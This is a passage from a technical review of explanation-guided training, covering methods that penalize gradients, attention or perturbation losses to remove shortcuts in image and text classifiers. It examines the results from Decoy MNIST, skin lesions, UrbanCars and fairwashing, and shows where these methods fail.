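Rollout explanations are harder to improve superficially, and joint training hardly changed them. Their score rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, and their explanation loss was 0.064, twice the 0.032 reached by training on that loss alone. This is partly because the researchers tried only penalty strengths from 0.6 to 1.4 and chose among them by classification loss. When they raised the strength as far as 100, the explanation loss fell to its minimum, but classification got worse, more so with rollout than with top-layer attention.

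They describe this as a lack of synergy between the two losses. *Machine Learning from Explanations* similarly objects that, in earlier methods for images, the gradients of the label loss and the explanation loss can point in different directions and lead the network to a poor solution.

To see what a fully satisfied penalty would do, Ferreira and colleagues minimized the classification loss under a limit on the explanation loss:

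$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

When the limit $b$ on the explanation loss was set near the lowest value that loss could reach, guiding rollout made every explainer give more weight to the marked words, and DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3. The same limit on top-layer attention left DecompX at 56.8, so strict enforcement didn't help when the guided explainer covered only one layer.

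Constrained rollout also lowered F1 on all four collections of reviews from other sources, by 1.5 to 2.5 points (from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews, for example). F1 fell further on the original film reviews, from 94.4 to 91.1, so the constraint seems to have made the model worse in general rather than specifically less robust to distribution shift. Constrained gradient times input lowered F1 much more, from 91.0 to 75.8 on long film reviews, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Only about one run in three satisfied both losses.

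Joint attention guidance hardly affected DecompX explanations, yet it had the best average F1 on long film reviews, at 93.1. Much of this gain came from fewer bad runs, as also happened in *ER-Test*. Something other than greater reliance on the marked words probably caused the gain.

### Plausibility as a predictor of accuracy

Ferreira and colleagues plotted individual runs and found no clear relationship between the plausibility of a run's attributions and its F1 on reviews from elsewhere, whether they measured plausibility on the original reviews or on the new texts. If relying on marked words made models more robust, the runs with the most plausible attributions should have done best on the new texts. Ying and colleagues similarly found only a weak link between plausibility and accuracy for questions about images.

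The study used one pretrained model and one task, and it planted no shortcut. An unmarked word in a film review may be useful context, so a model that keeps using it isn't necessarily wrong to do so. The experiment therefore shows that an attention penalty can leave what a model relies on largely unchanged, but it doesn't test whether the penalty can remove a known shortcut.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested attention guidance more widely, on six datasets with four kinds of language model. It sometimes improved classification on unfamiliar topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. They also measured each model's confidence on the full text and on the marked words alone. BERT was generally more confident with the full text, which suggests that unmarked words carry useful information. That may be one reason why forcing a model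 to rely on the marked words lowers its accuracy.

Researchers still train attention directly on human markings. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) adds a squared-error loss between attention and the markings, and aims for explanations that are both plausible and faithful. Given Ferreira and colleagues' results, the attention map alone is poor evidence of faithfulness.

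### Six corrections on Decoy MNIST

Images with a planted shortcut allow a clearer test, because accuracy on randomized squares shows independently whether the network still follows them. Friedrich and colleagues scored their six correction methods with three explainers, and Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, added integrated gradients and combinations of penalties. Both studies use a wrong-reason score, the share of pixels in the marked area whose attribution exceeds a threshold:

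$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_p M_p\,\mathbf 1[e_p>\alpha]}{\sum_p M_p}$$

Here $M_p$ is 1 inside the corner square, and $e_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, with negative values set to zero and the rest scaled between 0 and 1. The threshold $\alpha$ can be the average over all test attributions. A score of 25 percent means that, on average, 4 of the 16 pixels in the square exceed $\alpha$. Because of the scaling, the score measures how prominent the square is within the attribution map, not how strongly it affects the output.

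The table gives test accuracy and wrong-reason scores in percent, averaged over five runs. A network trained without squares reached 98.8 percent accuracy. The "wrong mask" column gives the change in accuracy from plain training, in percentage points, when the mask covered a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the digit.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong mask | Input gradients | GradCAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
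|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | – | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | +3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4 | −4.2 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 |
| Right for Better Reasons | 99.1 | −22.1 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | +17.8 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT (squared-error version) | 96.6 | +4.1 | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 |
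| Counterexamples | 98.9 | +0.3 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 |
| Three penalties combined | 98.3 | – | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

(The 2022 study prints 11.9 instead of 21.9 for HINT's input gradients, while all the other shared scores for Decoy MNIST match.)

The input-gradient and GradCAM penalties each had their best result on the explainer they guided, with smaller improvements on other explainers. The input-gradient penalty brought the gradient score to zero, while LIME still marked about a third of the square. The integrated-gradients score also fell to zero without being part of the loss, but integrated gradients are averages of input gradients, so this is hardly an independent check. A useful held-out explainer should work differently from the guided one.

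The wrong masks test whether the content of the correction mattered. With the input-gradient penalty, a correct mask raised accuracy by 19.9 points and a wrong one by 3.3, which is within the variation between runs. On this task, the penalty passes the kind of control that HINT and SCR failed on questions about images. CDEP fails it, since a wrong mask helped almost as much as a correct one (17.8 points against 18.2). An empty mask raised CDEP's accuracy by only 3.5 points, so suppressing an irrelevant part of the image seems to have produced most of the gain. CDEP also gained 12.2 points from a wrong mask when the researchers put the same squares on pictures of clothing, which weakens the case that its success came from the mask marking the shortcut. Right for Better Reasons became very unstable, and the researchers presume that some of its runs collapsed to random guessing.

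### Disagreement without relocation

The network's accuracy makes it unlikely that LIME's remaining score reflects use of the squares that gradients could not show. In the test images, the square's shade is random and matches the digit only about one time in ten, so a network that followed it would often be wrong. The network trained with the input-gradient penalty was wrong on only 1.2 percent of images, the same as one trained without any squares. The square may still have affected the network's confidence, but it could have decided very few answers.

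The results for training on counterexamples, which uses no explainer in its loss, support this reading. Accuracy recovered fully, but LIME's score was 36.9, slightly higher than under the input-gradient penalty. Penalizing input gradients, GradCAM and influence functions together lowered LIME's score only to 27.9 and did not improve accuracy.

HINT's results show that explanation scores can be a poor guide to a network's behaviour. On the digits, HINT raised accuracy to 96.6 percent, even though GradCAM, the explainer it guided, marked more of the square than before. On the clothing pictures, accuracy stayed at 58.2 percent, no better than with plain training. LIME's score there was 51.4, about the same as on the digits, although only the digit network had largely stopped following the squares.

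Neither study reports scores for a control network trained on images without squares, so it is unclear how much of LIME's remaining 32 percent is what LIME would assign to any grey patch on a black background.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran such a control with other explainers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark partly covered 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third, on none. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class.

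The researchers then used five explainers, including integrated gradients, to explain the same test pictures with and without a watermark. When the watermark was present, pixels in its area got about twice the average attribution, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been a shortcut or noise in training explained at most 3 percent. Attribution to the watermark was highest for networks trained without it.

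Clark and colleagues conclude that these explainers respond mainly to conspicuous structures in the picture. For two of them, storing bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones made the watermarked area score lower instead of higher, although the pictures looked the same. Some of the attribution may still be faithful, because watermarks did affect the output of networks trained without them. Those networks had an AUC of 0.87 on a test set in which half the pictures had watermarks, compared with 0.90 on pictures without watermarks. The study covered only convolutional networks with default explainer settings, and it did not test LIME, GradCAM or plain input gradients. But it shows that a held-out explainer can keep marking a feature for reasons unrelated to a shortcut.

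Agreement between explainers can also mislead. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks so that gradients and integrated gradients would agree, without telling them which features were relevant. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, neither of which was in the loss, rose from 56 to 79 percent. The researchers suggest that the training makes the network closer to a linear function, for which explainers tend to agree. Such a network could rely entirely on a shortcut, and all its explanations would highlight that shortcut. A penalty can therefore change held-out explanations by making the network simpler. Measuring the shortcut's own score as well as agreement avoids part of this problem.

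### Skin photographs

On real photographs, the results were less clear for both accuracy and explanations. Friedrich and colleagues penalized explanations that highlighted the coloured patches in ISIC19, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. The input-gradient penalty halved the wrong-reason score for gradients, from 33.2 to 16.6, but lowered the score for LIME, which was not penalized, only from 63.6 to 58.9. The GradCAM penalty lowered the LIME score much further, to 34.7. Accuracy on photographs without patches was 88.4 percent with both plain training and the GradCAM penalty, and 88.1 percent with the input-gradient penalty.

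Friedrich and colleagues checked whether the patches still helped by comparing two test sets with the same malignant lesions. The benign photographs had patches in one set and none in the other. Networks with plain training scored 93.0 percent with patches and 88.4 without, a gap of 4.6 points. The gap grew to 6.1 points with the input-gradient penalty and shrank to 3.9 with the GradCAM penalty, the smallest of any method. They conclude that the networks still used the patches to some extent.

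The benign lesions differ between the two sets, so those with patches may simply be easier to classify. But the photographs were the same for every network, and if patches caused much of the original gap, removing the shortcut should have narrowed it more. On this evidence, LIME's map improved greatly under the GradCAM penalty, but the network's behaviour changed little. A better test would be to add a patch to a photograph that lacks one and check whether the diagnosis changes.

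For the network corrected with the input-gradient penalty on the patches, a GradCAM map highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, which Friedrich and colleagues identify as a shortcut they had not known about. They consider this a benefit of the method because a person could now correct for the corners too, but they warn that avoiding one wrong reason by using another is not desirable. The map doesn't show whether the network started using the corners because of the penalty or had used them all along. It also doesn't show that the corners affected the diagnosis. Testing that would require brightening them and checking whether the prediction changed.

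## How can a model satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut?

On the skin photographs, the input-gradient penalty halved the gradient score for the coloured patches, but the patches apparently still affected the diagnosis. This can happen because the gradient measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the image. Adding or removing a patch is a large change, and the gradient may be almost useless for predicting its effect.

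Take a shortcut $s$ that is either 0 or 1, such as the absence or presence of a patch. Suppose a network adds the following to its logit:

$$c(s)=10\,\sigma\big(40(s-0.5)\big)-5,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, so the shortcut contributes almost exactly −5 at $s=0$ and +5 at $s=1$. If the other features contribute nothing, switching $s$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the first class from 0.7 to 99.3 percent. But the gradient at both values is only about 0.0000008. The penalty squares this gradient and multiplies it by 1,000, the strength that Ross and colleagues usually used, which adds less than a billionth to the loss.

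The straight line $10s-5$ gives practically the same outputs at 0 and 1, but its squared slope is 100. Cross-entropy is practically the same for both functions because it only uses outputs at values that occur in the data, while the penalty is much lower for the step. Training could reach the step gradually. If an adjustable steepness $a$ replaces the 40, the slope at the data values is largest at $a\approx3.1$. Above that value, sharpening the step lowers the penalty, just as weakening the shortcut would, and doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data.

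With units of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$, the gradient can be exactly zero. The function $50\max(0,s-0.4)-50\max(0,s-0.6)$ is 0 at $s=0$ and 10 at $s=1$, but its gradient is zero at both points. At $s=0$ both units are off, and at $s=1$ both are on and their slopes cancel.

Integrated gradients would reveal the step, because they give $s=1$ a score of 10 when the baseline is $s=0$. A penalty on expected gradients would also detect the step on average, but most single draws would land on a flat part, because 90 percent of the rise happens within about a seventh of the path.

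Such a step is possible, but training with a gradient penalty may not usually produce one. On Decoy MNIST, a network could have used a staircase that is flat at each of the ten shades. That network would still have followed the squares when their shades became random, but Ross and colleagues' network regained normal accuracy.

### Same outputs, different gradients

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that this freedom is very general. An image with $D$ pixels is a point in a $D$-dimensional space, but real images fill only a thin part of that space. For example, slanting or thickening the strokes of a seven gives another plausible seven, but most ways of changing individual pixels give images that never occur. The theorem assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface $S$, called the data manifold, whose dimension $d$ is much smaller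 than $D$.

Take any classifier $g$ with bounded gradients and any target explanation $h$, and scale both so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that, for every $x$ on $S$,

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big(\frac{\partial\tilde g}{\partial x_i}(x)-h_i(x)\Big)^2\le\frac dD$$

The twin has the same training, validation and test error as the original, but its gradients nearly match the target. For example, if 28×28 images had 20 dimensions of real variation, the mean squared error between the gradients and the target would be at most 20/784, or about 0.026.

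The proof starts near one data point, with coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$ that run along the surface and $v_1,\dots,v_{D-d}$ that lead away from it and equal zero on it. The twin is

$$\tilde g(u,v)=g(u,0)+\sum_j c_j(u)\,v_j$$

Every $v_j$ is zero on the data, so the added sum is also zero there. But the gradient in direction $v_j$ is $c_j$, which can have any value. A standard technique joins these local pieces into one smooth function. Only the $d$ gradient components along the surface stay fixed, and each can differ from its target by at most 1, which gives the bound $d/D$.

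Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants using a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40 percent of income. Since $0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the explanation now seems to be almost entirely about income and taxes.

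This trick would satisfy some explanation penalties but not others. Gender's share of the total weight falls from 90 percent to less than 0.1 percent, so a score that normalizes attributions would show almost no reliance on gender. Ross and colleagues' penalty uses the unnormalized gradient for gender, which is still 0.9.

A network can hide a shortcut from that penalty only if the data leave its output undetermined along the direction of the shortcut. If the data contained the same pen strokes with every shade of grey square, the outputs on those images would fix the gradient with respect to the square's brightness. When a patch is only ever present or absent, the data don't determine the outputs for values in between, as in the step example.

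The theorem shows that such twins exist, but it doesn't show that training with an explanation penalty finds them. Anders and colleagues found some by directly training a second network to match the first one's outputs while producing explanations that matched a picture of the number 42. On digits, clothing and everyday objects, accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent, and the explanations closely resembled the target. The same manipulated network produced misleading explanations with gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so agreement among these three methods is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

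That loss resembles an explanation penalty, with one term for outputs and one for explanations. But it required the new network to reproduce the old one's answers, so the network could succeed only by changing the explanation without changing the behaviour. With an explanation penalty, the outputs only have to match the correct labels, which a network can also achieve by using the core feature. How often it does so has to be tested. In Ferreira and colleagues' text classifier, for example, guiding the top layer's attention left the model's reliance on other words largely unchanged.

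Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface the data lie on, which is the same for both twins. They estimate this surface from neighbouring images or with a second network, which took 48 hours on four GPUs for photographs of everyday objects. This makes manipulation harder, but it wouldn't help with the step. If the data contain only $s=0$ and $s=1$, no direction along the surface leads from one to the other, so the method discards the gradient for $s$.

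### Perturbing the irrelevant features

In 2023, Heo, Piratla and colleagues, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, took the explainer out of the loss. If a feature is irrelevant, the network should give the right answer whatever value that feature has, so they train it on altered values directly:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),\,y_n\big)\Big\}$$

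$\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so $\epsilon$ changes only the pixels that the mask $m_n$ marks as irrelevant, each by at most $\kappa$. The maximum is taken at the change that hurts the prediction most. This resembles training on counterexamples, except that it uses the worst replacement within range instead of a random one.

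Finding the true maximum is too hard for most networks, so Heo and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- **Random noise** averages the loss over random changes to the marked pixels.
- **Adversarial search** takes seven gradient steps towards a harmful change, but can get stuck before finding the worst one.
- **Interval bounds** pass the whole range of pixel values through the network at once. They give the lowest score the correct class could get and the highest scores the others could get. The result may overstate the worst loss but never understates it.

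With $\kappa=1$, these perturbations would cover both values of $s$ in the step example, and the loss would expose the dependence. With $\kappa=0.3$, the logit would change by only 0.003. Pal and colleagues derived a general version of this limit for random noise. Their method, described in Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, adds noise to a compressed code of each image and penalizes the resulting change in the output. For small noise $\alpha e$, with $e$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, that penalty is approximately

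$$\mathbb E\big[(f(s+\alpha e)-f(s))^2\big]\approx\alpha^2 f'(s)^2$$

which is just a gradient penalty with strength $\alpha^2$. (Their full loss also includes a term for curvature.) Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never get from $s=0$ past the midpoint of the step. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would do so in 16 percent of draws, and the approximation would no longer hold.

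Pal and colleagues use no masks and instead add the most noise to the parts of the code that correlate most strongly with the label, assuming these are shortcuts. If a core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does, the method would suppress the core feature instead.

### Why gradient penalties need smoothing

If a function can't bend sharply, a flat slope at the training points also limits how much it can change between them. Heo and colleagues argue that gradient penalties therefore depend on strong smoothing, for example through weight decay. They trained a small network to classify points in a plane while ignoring the vertical coordinate. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes ran vertically near every training point but curved in between. Strong weight decay straightened it. Training with interval bounds gave a nearly vertical boundary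 without weight decay.

Their theoretical argument uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its length scale determines how far an input must move before the output changes much. They require a slope of zero in the shortcut's direction at every training point, then move the shortcut by $\delta$. The output change scales with $\delta\rho$, where $\rho$ is the expected value of one over the squared length scale. For a given $\delta$, this change is small only if $\rho$ is small, meaning the function is very smooth. The derivation uses approximations and has terms that can take either sign, so it is better read as a scaling argument than as a strict lower bound.

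For training with perturbations, they derive the bound

$$\lvert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rvert\le 2C\rho\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the largest distance and output involved. $C$ is the largest gap, in the shortcut's direction, between any possible input and the nearest one that training has covered. Better coverage shrinks $C$, so the function doesn't have to be smooth.

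They also derive a bound for networks with one hidden layer of $\max(0,\cdot)$ units. Even if the gradient for the shortcut is zero at a training point, the possible change in output grows with the size of the weights. Changing the shortcut's value can switch on units that were off at that point, and the gradient there didn't include their slopes.

Smoothing through weight decay also limits the use of core features. On the beet-leaf photographs, the attributions of the network trained with a gradient penalty were all on the leaf, but only in one small area. Heo and colleagues think too much smoothing probably caused this.

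### Results with perturbations

The original Decoy MNIST was too easy to show differences between the methods, so Heo and colleagues built a harder version. In it, a coloured decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. They tuned weight decay to give the gradient penalty the smoothing it needs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. For the digit and leaf datasets, each class is a group.

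| Training | Harder Decoy MNIST | Beet leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial search + gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

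On the digits, perturbations did little better than the gradient penalty, but combining the two worked far better than either alone because their weaknesses are complementary. The gradient penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but this was still a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had suppressed both. With interval bounds, the decoy's gradient was only 5 percent of the digit's, but at 6.7 it was still large.

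Perturbations work less well when many pixels carry the same shortcut. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model trained with random noise. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label, and one core feature equals the label plus noise with variance $1/K$. The core feature then gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K=10$, this weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature, but 0.025 if there are 392, half the pixels of an MNIST image. Independent noise in hundreds of pixels averages out, so the model can still use the shortcut. A worst-case change could shift all the pixels in the same direction, but finding it is harder in so many dimensions.

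The range of the perturbations had a large effect, as the step example suggests. Adversarial search combined with the gradient penalty scored 95.8 percent on the worst digit with $\kappa=3$, but 30.0 percent with $\kappa=0.1$.

Heo and colleagues also took skin photographs of benign lesions with a coloured patch and painted over the patch with its average colour, so that it looked like skin. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent for networks trained with adversarial search, from 98.5 to 81.6 percent with interval bounds, and from 99.6 to 82.5 percent with interval bounds plus the gradient penalty. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 17 points, and Heo and colleagues give no figure for plain training. Painting over a patch may also leave marks that confuse a network. But falls this large suggest that many diagnoses still depended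 on the patch, even in networks trained to ignore changes to it.

Worst-group scores improved, but all the methods in the table recognized fewer cancers than plain training, which recognized 79.6 percent. Adversarial search with the gradient penalty recognized 70.4 percent, and the gradient penalty alone 63.2 percent. Some of this loss may come from giving up the shortcut, because no malignant photograph in this collection has a patch, so a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer will catch more cancers.

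On these photographs, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long as plain training. Training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty, 4.9 times with adversarial search, and seven times with adversarial search and the gradient penalty combined.

### Penalizing the gradient across a neighbourhood

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the steepest point near each training example:

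$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2$$

Again, $\xi$ changes only the marked features. If the gradient with respect to those features is at most $\delta^*$ at every point within distance $\varepsilon$, changing them by up to $\varepsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta^*\varepsilon$, because the total change is the gradient added up along the path. The paper gives a looser bound, $\delta^*\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon/2)$. Its proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also limits the curvature, which is false for a function with many tiny, sharp ripples. The simpler argument above still supports the conclusion.

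For the step example, the next table shows what the two remedies can detect from $s=0$ at different distances.

| Distance searched | Largest change in the logit | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 |

The robust penalty detects the step slightly earlier than a perturbation loss does, because the slope rises before the output has changed much. Neither detects it if the search stops at 0.2.

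This maximum is also too hard to compute exactly. The random version samples nearby points and keeps the worst, the adversarial version searches for the worst point with gradient steps, and the certified version uses interval bounds. The first two can miss a steep point, so only the certified version can give a guarantee. As printed, the formulas for the random and certified versions measure how much the gradient changes near the example, not how large it is. On their own, they would give zero penalty to a network whose output depends linearly on the shortcut, so training must also keep the gradient small, as the main objective does.

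The decoy skin images have a coloured square in one corner that reveals the diagnosis. In the decoy film reviews, positive training reviews begin with "spielberg" and negative ones with "jonah". The figures below are worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Decoy film reviews | Skin lesions | Beet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
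| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Interval bounds + gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Robust penalty, random | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Robust penalty, adversarial | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Robust penalty, certified | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The certified version clearly outperformed earlier methods on the decoy images and the leaves. On the skin lesions, its lead over the older combination of interval bounds and a gradient penalty was within the variation between runs. The random version did worse than that combination on the leaves, with a standard deviation of 29 points.

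For text, the adversarial version replaces suspicious words with others from a prepared list and penalizes the resulting gradients. Swapping "jonah" for "spielberg" is a large change, so this version compares the values that matter, but only for shortcuts on the list.

The researchers also computed bounds on how much the gradients could vary inside and outside the masks. On Decoy MNIST, the certified version reduced the variation inside the mask to 2 percent of that outside, as expected from a targeted effect. On the leaves, it reduced the variation about 45-fold in both places, so general smoothing may explain part of the large accuracy gain there. Masks in the wrong place lowered accuracy on the decoy images, so it mattered which regions the masks covered in those tests, but the study reports no such control for the real photographs.

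On Decoy MNIST, accuracy under the ordinary gradient penalty and the adversarial robust penalty depended heavily on the amount of weight decay but hardly at all on how many images had masks. The certified version used no weight decay there and failed only when there were no masks at all. The researchers suspect that in much earlier work, weight decay did most to reduce reliance on shortcuts, or was at least indispensable. Friedrich and colleagues' results count partly against this, since their gradient penalty helped far more with correct masks than with wrong ones.

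That version's accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers, and interval bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks. For ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, and the language model BERT, they report results only for the random and adversarial versions, which offer no guarantee.

Both remedies also depend on which images have masks. In the skin-lesion collection, only benign photographs with patches have masks. The perturbations and the robust penalty therefore vary existing patches but never add one to a photograph of a malignant lesion. A network could satisfy either loss on every training image and still classify a malignant lesion as benign when a patch appears next to it.

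## Does suppressing one shortcut push the model onto another?

Decoy MNIST has only one planted shortcut, so a network that gives up the grey square has little to fall back on except the pen strokes. Suppose instead that every image had two grey squares of the same shade, in opposite corners. A linear model shows what a penalty on one of them would do. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shades of the two squares and $c$ the core feature:

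$$f=w_a\,a+w_b\,b+w_c\,c$$

In the training data $a=b$, so the output depends only on the sum $w_a+w_b$. Training might settle on $w_a=w_b=1$. Suppose we then add a penalty $\lambda w_a^2$, which for a linear model is $\lambda$ times the squared input gradient at square $a$. The weights $w_a=0$ and $w_b=2$ give the same output on every training image with zero penalty, so any $\lambda>0$ favors them, however small. Square $a$ then has no attribution and repainting it doesn't change the output, but repainting square $b$ changes the output twice as much as before.

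The penalized model can do worse than the original. If the two squares in the test images have independent random shades, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the errors from $a$ and $b$ partly cancel in the original model. The squares add $2\sigma^2$ to the variance of its output, but they add $4\sigma^2$ in the penalized model, where all the weight is on $b$.

Real shortcuts are rarely exact copies. In least-squares regression, forcing $w_a$ to zero changes each remaining weight $w_j$ to

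$$w_j'=w_j+\gamma_j\,w_a$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the best linear prediction of $a$ from the remaining features. If that prediction is $0.6b+0.3c$, a weight of 1 on $a$ turns into an extra 0.6 on $b$ and 0.3 on $c$. The penalty then pushes the model partly onto the other shortcut and partly onto the core feature.

### Moving a network on purpose

Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another on toy images of 5×5 pixels, with four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither is true, so either rule alone classifies every image correctly.

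Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the penalty's mask covered the corners, it learned the top-row rule. At intermediate settings it used a mixture, and the shares of large gradients in the two places almost always added up to 1, so whatever share the corners lost, the top row gained. Whether this counts as removal or relocation depends on which rule would survive a distribution shift, and the penalty contains no information about that.

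Penalizing the corners also lowered accuracy when the training set was small. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, because four corners can match in only 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24. When the mask instead covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95 percent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Such a mask leaves the network no other rule to switch to, but someone has to know where the right feature is.

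Their "find another explanation" procedure does the same without human masks, by masking the pixels that earlier networks relied on most. On the toy images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and did no better than guessing, since no other rule was left.

On the table that combined iris and tumour measurements, the first network relied heavily on the iris columns. Later networks did worse in training but better on test data without those columns. The procedure found a better rule only because the next available one happened to be right. Ross and colleagues suggest using the number of distinct accurate models as a rough measure of a dataset's redundancy. In a highly redundant dataset, a network steered away from one shortcut can learn many other rules instead.

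### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, to test what happens when a method targets only one. Each image shows a car in the centre, a background, and an object to the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95 percent of city cars have a city background, and 95 percent have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two shortcuts are independent within each class, so both point to the wrong class in only 0.25 percent of training images.

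Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls when one or both shortcuts mislead. The table converts these drops into percent accuracies. "Usual mix" weights the test groups by how often they appear in training.

| Training | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| GroupDRO, both shortcuts labelled | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
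| GroupDRO, background labelled | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labelled | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Domain-independent training, background labelled | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Group subsampling, object labelled | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| EIIL, labels guessed after one pass | 95.5 | 91.3 | 70.8 | 50.6 |
| EIIL, labels guessed after two passes | 95.5 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 45.9 |
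| CutMix | 96.6 | 51.6 | 91.8 | 10.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Li and colleagues tried four methods that use shortcut labels. When a method had labels for only one shortcut, it raised accuracy where that shortcut misleads but lowered accuracy where the other one does. With background labels, for example, GroupDRO gained 9.5 points where the background misleads and lost 17.3 where the object misleads. A researcher who tested only for the background shortcut would have seen a clear success and missed the drop.

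EIIL guesses the labels from a partly trained network instead of requiring them. After one pass through the data, the plain network's answers matched the background 82.6 percent of the time and the object 60.6 percent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 percent. EIIL therefore corrected mainly for the background when it guessed after one pass, and mainly for the object when it guessed after two. In both cases, the other shortcut did more damage than under plain training.

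Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures do. When they put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark also affected larger models trained on billions of web images, but less strongly.

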